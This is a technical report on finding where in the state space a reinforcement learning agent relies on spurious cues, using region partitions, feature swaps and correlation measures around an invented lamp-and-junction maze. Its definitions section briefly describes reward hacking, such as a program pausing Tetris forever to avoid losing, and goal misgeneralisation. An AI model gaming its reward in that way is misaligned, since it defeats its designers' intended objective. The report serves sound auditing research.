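# Localising shortcut learning in reinforcement learning agents by region of the state space

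## What a shortcut is in a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a maze, and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent has learned a shortcut if its behaviour depends on something that happened to accompany the right action during training but may not accompany it afterwards. For example, an agent that should walk to a goal may have learned to walk to a marker that usually stood beside it. As long as the marker and the goal stay together, an observer can't tell which one the agent is following. The marker may affect the agent's actions in some situations and not in others, and localising the shortcut means finding out in which situations it does.

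Later work mostly takes the term from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues' *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which is mainly about image classifiers. In a toy demonstration, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but guessed at random when position no longer matched shape. They also repeat an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by faint differences in wall colour but were actually using the smell of the paint.

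### States, policies and rewards

A state is the complete situation at one moment, and the state space is the set of all states the agent can be in. In the small gridworld that Langosco, Koch and colleagues used to test their definitions in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a state consists of the agent's row and column and the goal's row and column. An observation is what the agent receives of the state, for instance an image, and it may leave things out. Researchers often assume for simplicity that it leaves nothing out (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), and this is usually harmless for a maze seen from above.

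The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy, and whether an agent has a shortcut is normally a question about its policy at the end of training. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, calls the total reward the return. Each reward is only a number, so the reward for a correct left turn is the same whether the agent was heading for the goal or the marker.

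The training distribution describes which states the agent met in training and how often. It depends on how the designers chose to generate episodes (an episode is one run from start to finish) and on how the agent behaved, since an agent that never enters a room gets no experience of it.

### Intended and spurious features

The intended feature is the part of the observation that the designers want to guide the agent's behaviour, such as the goal's location. A spurious feature is a part of the observation that predicts the right action in training but may not do so afterwards. The training correlation is how well the spurious feature predicted the right action in the states the agent met in training.

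Nothing in the data marks which feature the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects. It is also hard to predict which feature a network will follow. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents on objects that combined a colour with a shape, and found that shape tended to guide later choices more strongly than colour.

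Some authors define a spurious feature more narrowly. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, a study of supervised learning, require that during training the feature carry information about the right answer that the relevant feature lacks, and that in deployment it carry no such information. A marker beside a fully visible goal would not qualify, because it adds no information for an agent that can see the goal. A policy can still come to depend on the marker. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, describe how this happens in robot policies, where a background texture may be easier for the network to learn than an object's shape and pose, even if shape and pose predict the correct action better. The broader definition is therefore more useful for agents that can see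 their goal.

### Neighbouring ideas

Reinforcement learning textbooks also use the word "shortcut" in its everyday sense. IntroRL, a software library, reproduces the "Shortcut Maze" from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, in which a shorter path to the goal opens partway through. The shortcuts in this report are properties of a policy rather than of a maze, and an agent with one may well take a longer path.

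Plain incompetence is a different failure from pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues describe two policies that have solved a maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal and are then put in a changed maze. One walks reliably to where the goal used to be, while the other has memorised a single route and behaves randomly anywhere off it. They compared how well two models explained each path, one a mixture of goal-seeking agents and the other a mixture of "devices", policies with no goal. The comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path to the goal's old position was goal-seeking, and 0.07 for the memorised route. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better internal model of the environment would probably fix incompetence, but could make an agent with the wrong goal worse, since it would pursue that goal more competently.

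The policy that walks to the old position is a case of goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in situations unlike those in training. Well-known examples are a game agent that runs to the end of the level instead of to the coin and a maze agent that heads for the top-right corner. Langosco and colleagues apply the term when reward in the new environment is low and the behaviour looks goal-directed by the test just described. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the term beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be able to carry out the intended task in the new setting. Goal misgeneralisation can occur only when training does not distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it "goal-environment ambiguity" when two goals produce the same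 behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it.

A shortcut and a misgeneralised goal often occur together, but the first term describes what a policy's action probabilities depend on, while the second describes where the agent ends up going, and how capably. A capable agent that depends heavily on the marker will pursue it once the marker and the goal are in different places. If the marker shifts the agent's action probabilities by only three or four percentage points, the agent will still reach the goal nearly every time, and it would be an exaggeration to say it has misgeneralised its goal.

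Finally, reward hacking comes from a fault in the reward. The agent does well by the reward its designers wrote but poorly by the one they intended (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, 2026). Geirhos and colleagues also count this as shortcut learning, and give the example of a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. It is better to keep the two apart, and Langosco and colleagues give a simple way to do so, which is to score the unwanted behaviour with the reward function used in training. Reward hacking scores high, while goal misgeneralisation scores low because the reward was right but the agent learned something else from it. One system can have both faults (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

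### Dependence or failure

Authors disagree on whether a shortcut has to do harm. For Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, a study of robot policies that follow spoken-style instructions, a policy with a shortcut exploits a correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule and consequently fails when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues build failure into their definition as well. Tong and colleagues do not. They write u for the feature that should determine the action a, and v for the one that should not, and the ideal policy satisfies

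P(a | u, v) = P(a | u).

This equality means that once u is known, the action probabilities do not depend on v. Any learned departure from it is a shortcut, regardless of its effect on the score.

An experiment in *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two definitions can differ. The agents were language models that could search the web or run Python code. The training set held 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 maths problems, which do not, and every factual question carried an irrelevant tag. After training, the researchers put the tag on maths problems. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level problems, one agent searched the web in 40.1% of cases with a tag resembling a web-index label and in 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without. The agent usually still got the answer right after a needless search,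 so checking only its answers would have shown almost no effect from the tag.

With another cue, an instruction about answer format, the pattern was nearly the reverse. Searches rose by only 9.5 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 11.8 points, from 93.4% to 81.6%. Even if every extra search had spoiled an answer, that would not explain the whole drop, so the cue must also have lowered accuracy in some other way. The size of a dependence is therefore a poor guide to the size of the harm, whether the dependence is large or small.

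If shortcuts are defined by failure, whether an agent has one depends on the choice of test. Gerigk and colleagues test robots on crossed pairs, which combine the instruction for one task with the visual cue of another, and count an episode as a success or as a shortcut, never both. That works when following the cue means reaching for the wrong bowl, but it leaves no category for an agent that follows the cue and succeeds. This report therefore defines a shortcut as a learned dependence of the policy on a spurious feature, harmful or not. Dependence can be measured in any single state without waiting for a failure, which is the deciding advantage for a study of where in the state space a shortcut occurs. The feature's influence is the amount by which the action probabilities change when only that feature is changed.

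This choice includes many trivial dependences, because networks respond slightly to almost everything in their input. Some of these dependences don't come from the training correlation, so calling a dependence "learned" requires separate evidence. Yang and colleagues provide such evidence. The web-index tag raised searches on GSM8K by 39.2 points in the model trained with it, compared with 1.4 points in a model trained on the same questions without the tag and 0.1 points in the model before training.

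### What an average hides

Suppose changing a spurious feature shifts the probability of an action by 0.30 in a tenth of training episodes and has no effect in the rest. The average influence is 0.03. An agent that shifts by 0.03 in every episode has the same average, but one would treat the two agents differently. The average also depends on how often each kind of episode occurs in training. If the affected kind makes up 60% of the episodes the agent meets in use, the average influence rises to 0.18 even though the policy has not changed.

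Classifiers have a related problem. Yang and colleagues note that standard training minimises average error, which can be low even when a model relies on a spurious attribute. Their remedy is to look at the group of examples on which the model performs worst. They define each group by a combination of the correct answer and the spurious attribute. For an agent, it also makes sense to divide states by other variables, such as the goal's position. A region is a subset of states defined this way, such as all states with the goal in the top rows.

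Shah and colleagues describe a case in which the fault occurs in one such subset. They prompted Gopher, a large language model, with ten worked dialogues in which it evaluated expressions like x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Each example had exactly two unknowns. The model also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked a redundant question, such as "What's 6?", before giving the answer. A test set with one to three unknowns would not have revealed the fault. This case did not involve reinforcement learning, but the same lesson applies there.

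Another of their examples shows how knowing where an agent fails can make the repair obvious to an auditor, someone who has to judge whether the agent is fit for use. In a gridworld, agents collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. It failed in states without monsters, which its training had rarely included. Episodes of 100 steps did include such states, and agents trained on them behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200 steps.

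Locating a shortcut may also help explain how the agent learned it. If the training correlation was strong in some regions and weak in others, an auditor can compare that pattern with the pattern of influence. A match may suggest that the agent learned the dependence from the correlation, but it is unclear how strong this evidence is.

### An invented example: the lamp at the junction

The agent in this example and all its numbers are invented. It sees a maze from above and chooses to go left or right at a T-junction. The goal is visible and appears equally often on each side, and the agent earns its reward by going to the goal's side. A lamp also stands on the left or right but has no effect on the reward. The goal's side is the intended feature and the lamp's side is the spurious one.

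The goal's row varies as well, and the rows fall into four bands, which serve as the regions.

| Band, by the goal's row (invented) | Share of training episodes | Lamp on the goal's side | Per 1,000 training episodes: lamp with goal / lamp opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 40% | 95% | 380 / 20 |
| Upper middle | 20% | 70% | 140 / 60 |
| Lower middle | 20% | 50% | 100 / 100 |
| Bottom | 20% | 50% | 100 / 100 |
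| All bands | 100% | 72% | 720 / 280 |

A policy that always followed the goal would have succeeded in every training episode, so this agent never needed the lamp. A policy that always followed the lamp would have succeeded in 72% of episodes. Following the lamp only in the top band, and the goal everywhere else, would have raised that to 98%. Following the lamp only in the bottom band would have given 90%. Training therefore penalised reliance on the lamp in every band, but least in the top band.

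None of this shows what the invented agent learned. A feature swap can test that by moving the lamp to the other side, leaving the goal and everything else in place, and comparing the agent's probability of going left before and after the move.

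## Dividing the state space into regions

The four bands of the invented maze form a partition of its states. A partition is a set of regions R₁, …, R_K that together cover the set S of states under study and do not overlap:

R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ R_K = S, and R_i ∩ R_j = ∅ whenever i ≠ j.

Every state belongs to exactly one region, so the average influence over S is the sum of the regional averages, each multiplied by its region's share of the states. If regions overlapped or left gaps, the sum would count some states twice or leave some out. Continuous variables need a rule for states exactly on a boundary. *Dynamic Programming for Structured Continuous Markov Decision Problems* (2012) uses rectangles that include their lower edges but not their upper ones, so a state on the edge between two rectangles belongs to only one.

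S can be a subset of the state space. In the lamp maze, the agent makes a single choice, so S contains only the states at the junction. In a larger maze, most squares may be corridor, where a competent agent has one sensible move and a cue can hardly change which move it makes. Including the corridors would lower the measured influence everywhere, so an auditor may prefer to keep only the squares where the path to the goal diverges from the path to the goal's old position.

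### Variables that can define a region

Any state variable, or combination of state variables, can define regions. The goal's position is often the natural choice, because designers decide where goals appear and the training correlation may vary with that decision. In most mazes the goal also stays in place for a whole episode, so each episode falls within one region and the training frequencies are easy to count. If the agent's position defines the regions instead, it changes at every step, so one episode passes through several regions and may add fifty states to one and two to another.

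The Taxi task, in which a taxi on a small grid picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, has both kinds of variable. *STACHE* (2025), a method for explaining single decisions, maps the policy's action at each taxi position, with a separate map for every pair of passenger location and destination. In the state it explains, the policy drives south, and it still does so for many other pairs. On a neighbouring square, with the same passenger location and destination, the policy drives west. Regions based only on passenger location and destination would average over that difference.

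A region can also depend on a relation between two positions. For an agent that may have learned to go where the goal used to be, the obvious relation is the distance between the goal and its usual place. Three regions (near, middling and far) may be enough, and they need much less data than one region per goal square. This division assumes that direction doesn't matter, but a goal five squares below its usual place may require quite a different route from one five squares to the left. The auditor must also choose between straight-line distance and the number of steps through the maze, since two squares on either side of a wall are close in a straight line but may be many steps apart.

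Finally, an auditor can group states by how often the agent visited them during training. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses the state occupancy distribution, which is the long-run probability of each state under a policy. A log of the training run is better for this purpose, because the finished policy may avoid states that the agent visited early in training. Visit counts are useful because an odd response in a rarely visited state may come from lack of experience rather than from any correlation. However, their effect is easy to confuse with that of the training correlation. In the invented example, the top band has the strongest correlation but also twice as many training episodes as any other band, so a peak of influence there would fit either explanation. Another band with many episodes and a weak correlation would help separate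 the two.

### Regions found from the data

When the auditor doesn't know which variable matters, several methods can find regions automatically, though most look for regions where the agent's behaviour is simple or uniform. *TripleTree* (2020) grows a decision tree, which repeatedly divides the states in two by a threshold on a single variable. It looks for regions where the agent's action, its expected future reward and the way the state changes over time are all similar. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) approximates a policy with a linear rule in each region, splits regions where the rule performs badly, and merges neighbouring regions with similar rules.

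*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) describes a later method of the same kind. It found three regions for a policy on MountainCarContinuous, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. In one region, the linear rule gave almost no weight to the car's position or velocity and pushed the car right at nearly full force. This helps describe the policy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature.

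*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to what an auditor of shortcuts needs. Its method, GADGET, grows a tree that splits where a feature's effect changes. In the simplest version, it takes each observation, varies the feature of interest while holding the other features fixed, and records the model's prediction at each value, which gives one curve per observation. GADGET subtracts each curve's mean so that only its shape remains. It then tries every available split and chooses the one that leaves the curves on each side most alike, measured by squared distance from the average curve on that side. It repeats this within each side until a stopping rule applies.

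They demonstrate the method on simulated data in which the outcome is 3x₁ + x₃ when x₃ is above zero and −3x₁ + x₃ otherwise, plus noise. A neural network fitted to 500 observations learned this relationship well, yet the average curve for x₁ was nearly flat, as if x₁ had no effect. GADGET split the data at x₃ = −0.003, which removed 98.6% of the variation among the curves for x₁. The effect of x₁ was strongly positive above the split and strongly negative below it.

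The method carries over easily to the lamp. The prediction is the probability of going left, and the feature has only two values, so each state's curve reduces to a single number:

d = P(left | lamp on the left) − P(left | lamp on the right).

GADGET's criterion then becomes half the sum of squared differences between each state's d and the average d of its region, so the method is an ordinary regression tree fitted to the results of feature swaps.

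A tree of this kind can't find the variable responsible for the change if the user hasn't included it among the variables the tree may split on. Correlated features can also lead the tree to split on the wrong variable. When Herbinger and colleagues raised the correlation between x₁ and x₃ to 0.9, the version described above chose the wrong variable for its first split in nine of 30 runs with a neural network. A version that uses only small changes around the observed data chose the right one every time. They attribute the errors to extrapolation, since varying one of two correlated features produces combinations that were rare in the training data. A feature swap in the invented top band also produces rare combinations, because only 20 of every 400 training episodes there had the lamp opposite the goal. The number of regions is also unstable. In another simulation, with five true regions,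 the simple version returned between two and seven over 30 runs with one type of model, although the median was five.

### Crossing regions with the cue

Studying a shortcut requires knowing both a state's region and whether the cue agreed with the right action in that state. In image classification, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cross |A| values of the spurious attribute with |Y| labels to make |A| × |Y| groups, an approach Yang and colleagues later adopted. Their Waterbirds dataset places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the usual way reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images but only 60.0% in its worst group.

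The same network had classified nearly every training image correctly, including those in the rare group, so an auditor who checked only training images would have found no fault in any group. For an agent, this is a reason to measure influence on newly generated states as well as on those it encountered in training.

Adding regions multiplies the number of groups again. With four bands, two sides for the goal and two for the lamp, the invented maze has 16 groups. For the counts below, we assume that the lamp is on the same side as the goal equally often whichever side the goal is on.

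| Band (invented; per 1,000 training episodes) | Goal left, lamp left | Goal left, lamp right | Goal right, lamp left | Goal right, lamp right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 190 | 10 | 10 | 190 |
| Upper middle | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Lower middle | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Bottom | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The top band is the largest but contains the two smallest cells. A strong training correlation always has this effect, because it leaves few cases in which the cue and the right action disagree, which are the cases that would show which one the agent follows.

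Yang and colleagues report results separately for each collection of questions. On DeepMath, a harder collection of maths problems than GSM8K, the web-index tag raised needless searches by 19.9 percentage points, about half its effect on GSM8K. The instruction about answer format raised them by 21.7 points, more than twice its effect on GSM8K. An average over the two collections would have hidden these differences, and someone who studied only the web-index tag might have concluded that GSM8K was the more vulnerable set.

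*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) includes a robot task in which half of the cells are empty in training. A simulated arm has to put a red cube on a green plate. In training, the cube and the plate are always on the same side of the table, either left or right. In the test, they are on opposite sides. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, scored 0.26 in the test, on a scale where its own score in the training arrangements is 1.00. The researchers' algorithm scored 0.77. During training, it replaces single components of the state with values from other states, which breaks up the correlation between the two positions.

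While the arm is reaching for the cube, the plate's position is irrelevant to where it should reach, although in training the plate was always on the same side of the table as the cube. Once the arm holds the cube, the plate's position becomes the intended feature. Ding and colleagues call this kind of correlation, between two parts of the state that both matter, a composition correlation. It would therefore make sense to divide the episode at the grasp and look for a shortcut in the stage before it. We can't tell from the reward for the whole episode at which stage the policy failed.

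The policy had not been trained on any crossed arrangements, so it may have scored low because these states were unfamiliar rather than because it was following the plate. One could test this by moving only the plate during the reach and checking whether the arm's direction shifts towards it. The same researchers' lifting task is easier to interpret because its cue, the cube's colour, is irrelevant throughout the task. The cube was green on the left and red on the right in training, and soft actor-critic scored 0.58 when the researchers swapped the colours.

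### Conditions for a usable partition

The auditor should choose the partition before seeing where the influence is large. If a policy has no regional differences, an auditor who tests 20 unrelated partitions at the 5% level still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Finding the regions from the data makes this problem worse, because the tree looks for the splits that make the regions differ most. The usual remedy is to find the regions with one set of states and measure the influence with another.

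Defining the regions by the influence itself would be equally circular. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes how to compute the importance of each feature in each state and attach the result to the state as a label. Such labels are useful for finding states worth examining, but an auditor who uses them to sort states into high-importance and low-importance regions is guaranteed to find that importance differs between the regions.

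The feature swap must also keep each state in its region. If moving the lamp in s produces s′, both states must belong to the same region, or the comparison mixes two regions. The bands meet this condition because moving the lamp doesn't move the goal. "States with the lamp on the goal's side" and "states within three squares of the lamp" do not meet it. The lamp's side can therefore define the cells within a region but not the region itself.

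Regions based on the agent's own action break this rule in the very states that matter most. If moving the lamp makes the agent turn right instead of left, the state leaves the region of left turns. Breaking results down by action can still be informative for other purposes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) did this for agents in RWARE, a simulated warehouse, and found that the predicate good_shelf was far more important to the loading action than it was on average over the whole policy.

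Finally, every region needs enough states for both measurements. To estimate the training correlation, the auditor needs states that the agent met in training, and these must include both values of the cue and more than one right action. To measure influence, the auditor can generate new states and swap the feature in them. Herbinger and colleagues required at least 40 observations per region in their simulations. If the agent never visited a region in training, the auditor can still measure the feature's influence there, but there is no training correlation. The auditor should mark the correlation as missing, because a zero would mean that the cue was present but uninformative.

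### One region for each goal square

Giving every goal square its own region keeps all the information about where the goal is, but it makes any correlation with the correct action undefined in the lamp maze. The goal square determines the goal's side, so the correct turn is the same in every state of a region. The correct action therefore has a standard deviation of zero, and a correlation coefficient divides by the standard deviation of each variable.

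If the correct action never varies within a region, the lamp's percentage of agreement with it can still be calculated but is no longer meaningful. When the goal square is on the left of the top band, for example, the lamp agrees with the correct action in 95% of episodes, but only because the lamp is on the left in 95% of them. A policy that always turned left would be correct every time without using the lamp or the goal. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) puts two states in the same region when the optimal policy takes the same action in both. This partition is valid and shows the policy clearly, but every region it produces has this problem.

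In larger mazes the problem is usually only partial, because the agent may approach the goal from several directions and the right action varies somewhat between squares. But if the right action is "up" in 97 of 100 states, the correlation estimate depends on the other three. Combining goal squares that require different actions remedies this, as the bands do by grouping left and right goals in the same rows. Influence doesn't have this problem, because the auditor can swap the lamp in any state. The auditor could therefore map influence by square and correlation by band, but would have to use the bands to compare the two.

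### When the cue is a place

The lamp and the goal are separate objects, so an auditor can move one without the other. Some shortcuts concern a place instead. Suppose that the goal was in the top-right corner of every training maze and that the agent has learned to go to that corner. Dividing the states by goal position then fails because the auditor can't move the corner, and because moving the goal changes both the intended feature and the region the state belongs to.

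The two measurements also can't be made in the same region. Training data are plentiful when the goal is in the corner, but the agent's behaviour there can't show whether it follows the goal or the corner. Its behaviour can show this only when the goal is elsewhere, where there are no training data from which to calculate a correlation. An auditor could map how strongly the corner attracts the agent for each goal position, and this might reveal a lot about the policy, but there would be no map of training correlations to compare it with.

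If retraining is possible, the designers can place the goal in the corner in, say, 90% of episodes and elsewhere in the rest, which gives the other regions some training data. This produces a different agent, perhaps one without the shortcut. For an existing agent, it is better to use the goal's distance from the corner only to describe the test states and to make no claim about regional correlations. The stacking task is a milder case because the auditor can move the plate. The cue there, the plate's side, is also a location, and in training the cube's side determined it completely, so regions based on the cube's side would contain no variation in the cue.

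### How fine the regions should be

Suppose an auditor has 400 pairs, each consisting of a state and a copy with the feature swapped, and the change in action probability has a standard deviation of 0.4 across pairs. If the auditor treats the whole state space as one region, the average change has a standard error of 0.4/√400 = 0.02. If the auditor divides the same pairs equally among the 81 squares of a nine-by-nine grid, each square gets about five, and the standard error for each square is about 0.18. In general, dividing the pairs equally among K regions multiplies the standard error for each region by √K.

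| Regions | Pairs in each | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.02 | ± 0.04 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.04 | ± 0.08 |
| 9 | 44 | 0.06 | ± 0.12 |
| 81 | 5 | 0.18 | ± 0.35 |

An average shift of 0.30 would stand out clearly in one of four regions but would be within the noise in a single square. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 in every square would take 32,400 pairs. A map of 81 squares is also likely to show a false hot spot. Even if the influence were the same everywhere, the highest of the 81 estimates would typically lie about 2.4 standard errors above the true value, which is more than 0.4 here.

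Coarse regions have the opposite fault of diluting local effects. Suppose that swapping the feature shifts the action probability by 0.45 when the goal is in one three-by-three patch of the grid, and has no effect elsewhere. The average shift over the whole grid is 0.05. If the auditor divides the grid into nine three-by-three blocks and one matches the patch exactly, the average in that block is the full 0.45. If the patch is instead offset from a block by one row and one column, it overlaps four blocks, with averages of 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. With a standard error of 0.06, the auditor would probably notice only the 0.20 and would underestimate the effect by more than half.

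An auditor can reasonably start with a few regions chosen for a stated reason, then divide any that look interesting, using new pairs for the finer measurement. It also helps to draw the pairs from many mazes. The formula above treats the 400 pairs as independent, but pairs from the same maze share its walls and often its goal, so they tend to give similar results. If all 400 came from only 40 mazes, the true standard errors would probably be larger than those in the table. If a region's pairs all came from one or two mazes, its result would reflect those mazes more than the region.

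## How strong the spurious correlation was in each region

After choosing the regions, the auditor can calculate how well the spurious cue predicted the correct action in each one. The simplest measure is the agreement rate p, the share of a region's training states in which the cue pointed to the correct action. In the invented lamp maze, p is the share of episodes with the lamp on the goal's side. With two possible actions, a useless cue still points to the correct one half the time, so p = 0.50 means no correlation.

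The correlation coefficient takes this baseline into account. Let Y be +1 when the goal is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, and let Z be the same for the lamp. If the goal and the lamp are each on the left half the time, both variables have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so their correlation is the average of YZ. The product is +1 when the sides agree and −1 when they differ, which gives

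corr(Y, Z) = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The formula doesn't hold when the sides are unbalanced. If the goal and the lamp were each on the left in 95% of a region's episodes, independently of each other, they would be on the same side in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of episodes, but their correlation would be zero. In such a region the auditor needs the general formula for a correlation coefficient. The lamp maze is balanced within every band, so the simpler formula works there.

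Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about the right action, in bits, from knowing the cue. In the balanced case the uncertainty without the cue is one bit, and the mutual information is

I(Y; Z) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Band (invented) | Agreement rate p | Correlation 2p − 1 | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Upper middle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
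| Lower middle | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| All bands pooled | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

All three measures rank the bands in the same order, but the gaps between bands differ by measure. The top band's correlation is a little over twice that of the upper middle band, while its mutual information is six times as high. An auditor comparing these figures with influence can rely more on the order than on the ratios.

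Mutual information is convenient when there are more than two actions or the cue has many values, but it doesn't show the direction of the correlation. If the lamp stood opposite the goal in 95% of episodes, the mutual information would again be 0.71 bits, but an agent that learned from the lamp would turn away from it. Estimates from small samples are also too high on average. With 20 states and an uninformative two-valued cue, the expected estimate is about 0.04 bits.

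The overall agreement rate of 72% is close to the rate in the upper middle band, but much lower than the rate in the top band and much higher than the rates in the lower two. If all four bands were equally common, the overall rate would be 66%, even if the rate within each band stayed the same.

### Information the goal already gives

These figures are for the lamp on its own. For an agent that can already see the goal, the lamp adds no information about which turn is correct. The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | G), where G is the goal's position, is zero in every band because the goal's position alone determines the correct turn.

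This would change if a wall hid the goal in some top-band episodes. In those episodes the lamp would supply 0.71 bits, and following it would be the best available policy, correct 95% of the time. Some influence from the lamp would then be a sensible response to missing information. Missing information can't explain the lamp's influence when the goal is fully visible.

The auditor should therefore check the extra information first. In the lamp maze it is zero everywhere, so the auditor can't use it to predict where a shortcut will be strongest. The plain correlation does differ between bands, but using it as a predictor assumes that an agent relies more on a cue where the cue was more reliable, even if the agent never needed the cue.

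### Correlations that the agent creates

In the lamp maze, every episode reaches the junction once, so the level generator (the program that places the goal and the lamp) determines all the correlations. In longer tasks, the agent's behaviour can produce correlations that the designers did not put there. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

One example is the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal showing which of two goals at the far end carries the reward. It can't see the signal again but can remember it. While the agent wanders at random, its location in the corridor is unrelated to the signal. Once it has learned the task, it may always take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its location then identifies the rewarded goal perfectly, so it can stop using the signal after the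 first step without losing any reward.

To define the effect, let Φ(s) be the part of state s that the agent's internal representation keeps, such as its location alone. A policy π confounds this representation if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same kind of inequality holds for the probability of what comes next. The left side is the reward in states that the policy actually visits with this value of Φ. The operator "do" means setting Φ to that value and considering every state that shares it, visited or not. At the green goal, the left side is +1, because the trained agent arrives there only after a green signal. The right side can be +1 or −1, because the signal could have been either colour.

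Suau and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, and averaged the results over ten runs. PPO learns only from episodes that its current policy has just generated, whereas DQN also reuses a store of earlier experience. In the test maze, a patch of ice pushed agents between the upper and lower paths. The PPO agents' test scores rose at first but fell as the agents settled on fixed paths. The DQN agents continued to do well on the ice, but they deteriorated too when the researchers cut the store from 100,000 experiences to the latest 10,000. A small store soon contains only episodes from nearly identical policies, in which location and signal always match.

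Noise can weaken this kind of correlation. When the researchers replaced 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones, the agents no longer got worse on the ice. Random noise was not enough in Key2Door, another of their environments, where the agent must take a key from one end of a corridor to a door at the other.

In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calculated how much the correlation in Key2Door depends on the policy. In this version, the agent can see its location and whether it has the key. It starts near the key, and location 6 is next to the door. An agent that chooses between left and right at random has the key on 83.2% of its visits to location 6. If it chooses the better action 70% of the time, the figure is 98.2%, and at 90% it is 99.9%. The environment is the same in all three cases, so inspecting the level generator alone would not reveal these rates.

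To build a regional map, the auditor should calculate the agreement rate from the training log separately for each period of training. A single average would combine early states, where location modestly predicted having the key, with later states, where it did so almost perfectly. If no log exists, rerunning policies saved at different stages of training can approximate these rates.

### How the advantage function changes the effect

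Suau also shows that the same correlation can have different effects depending on how the algorithm weights each experience. Some algorithms use the Q-value, which is the expected return after taking an action in a state. Others use the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the state's average value. If the network's representation treats several states as one, that average covers all of them, and the advantage becomes

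A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] × [Q(s, a) − Q̃].

Here P is the probability of this state-action pair among all pairs that share the same representation, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of the other pairs. The first factor is small for common pairs and close to 1 for rare ones.

Suppose the representation keeps only the agent's location. At location 6, the Q-value of moving right is 1 with the key and 0 without it, regardless of how the agent usually behaves. Under the random policy, the advantages are 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. When the agent chooses well 90% of the time, they are 0.006 and −0.994. Visits without the key are then very rare, but each one has far more weight than a visit with the key.

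In tests that started at location 6 without the key, agents trained on advantages did well and agents trained on Q-values did badly. Many PPO programs rescale the advantages in every batch to a standard range, which removes this benefit, and agents trained this way failed the test. Suau suggests that the rescaling also explains the PPO failures of 2023. Training on advantages and training on Q-values give the same gradient on average, so the difference arises from learning on limited batches. Larger batches helped the agents trained on Q-values in two of the three environments, but hardly at all in the Frozen T-Maze.

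These experiments don't fully separate how agents respond to a spurious correlation from how strong that correlation was in their training data. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on Q-values eventually ignored the signal almost everywhere except at the start, while agents trained on advantages continued to use it throughout the maze. But the agents trained on advantages also kept taking a variety of paths. Location was probably a poorer guide to the goal in their training data, so they may have had a weaker spurious correlation to learn from.

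### Whether reliance follows the strength of the correlation

In their study of tool-using language models, Yang and colleagues varied how strongly a cue correlated with factual questions. The cue was the instruction about answer format, which had appeared only on factual questions in the original experiment. They lowered the share of cued questions that were factual from 100% to 50% in steps, training a separate copy of a seven-billion-parameter model at each level. They then measured how much the cue raised the rate of needless searches on maths problems.

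| Cued training questions that called for search | Increase in searches on DeepMath (percentage points) | Increase in searches on GSM8K (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
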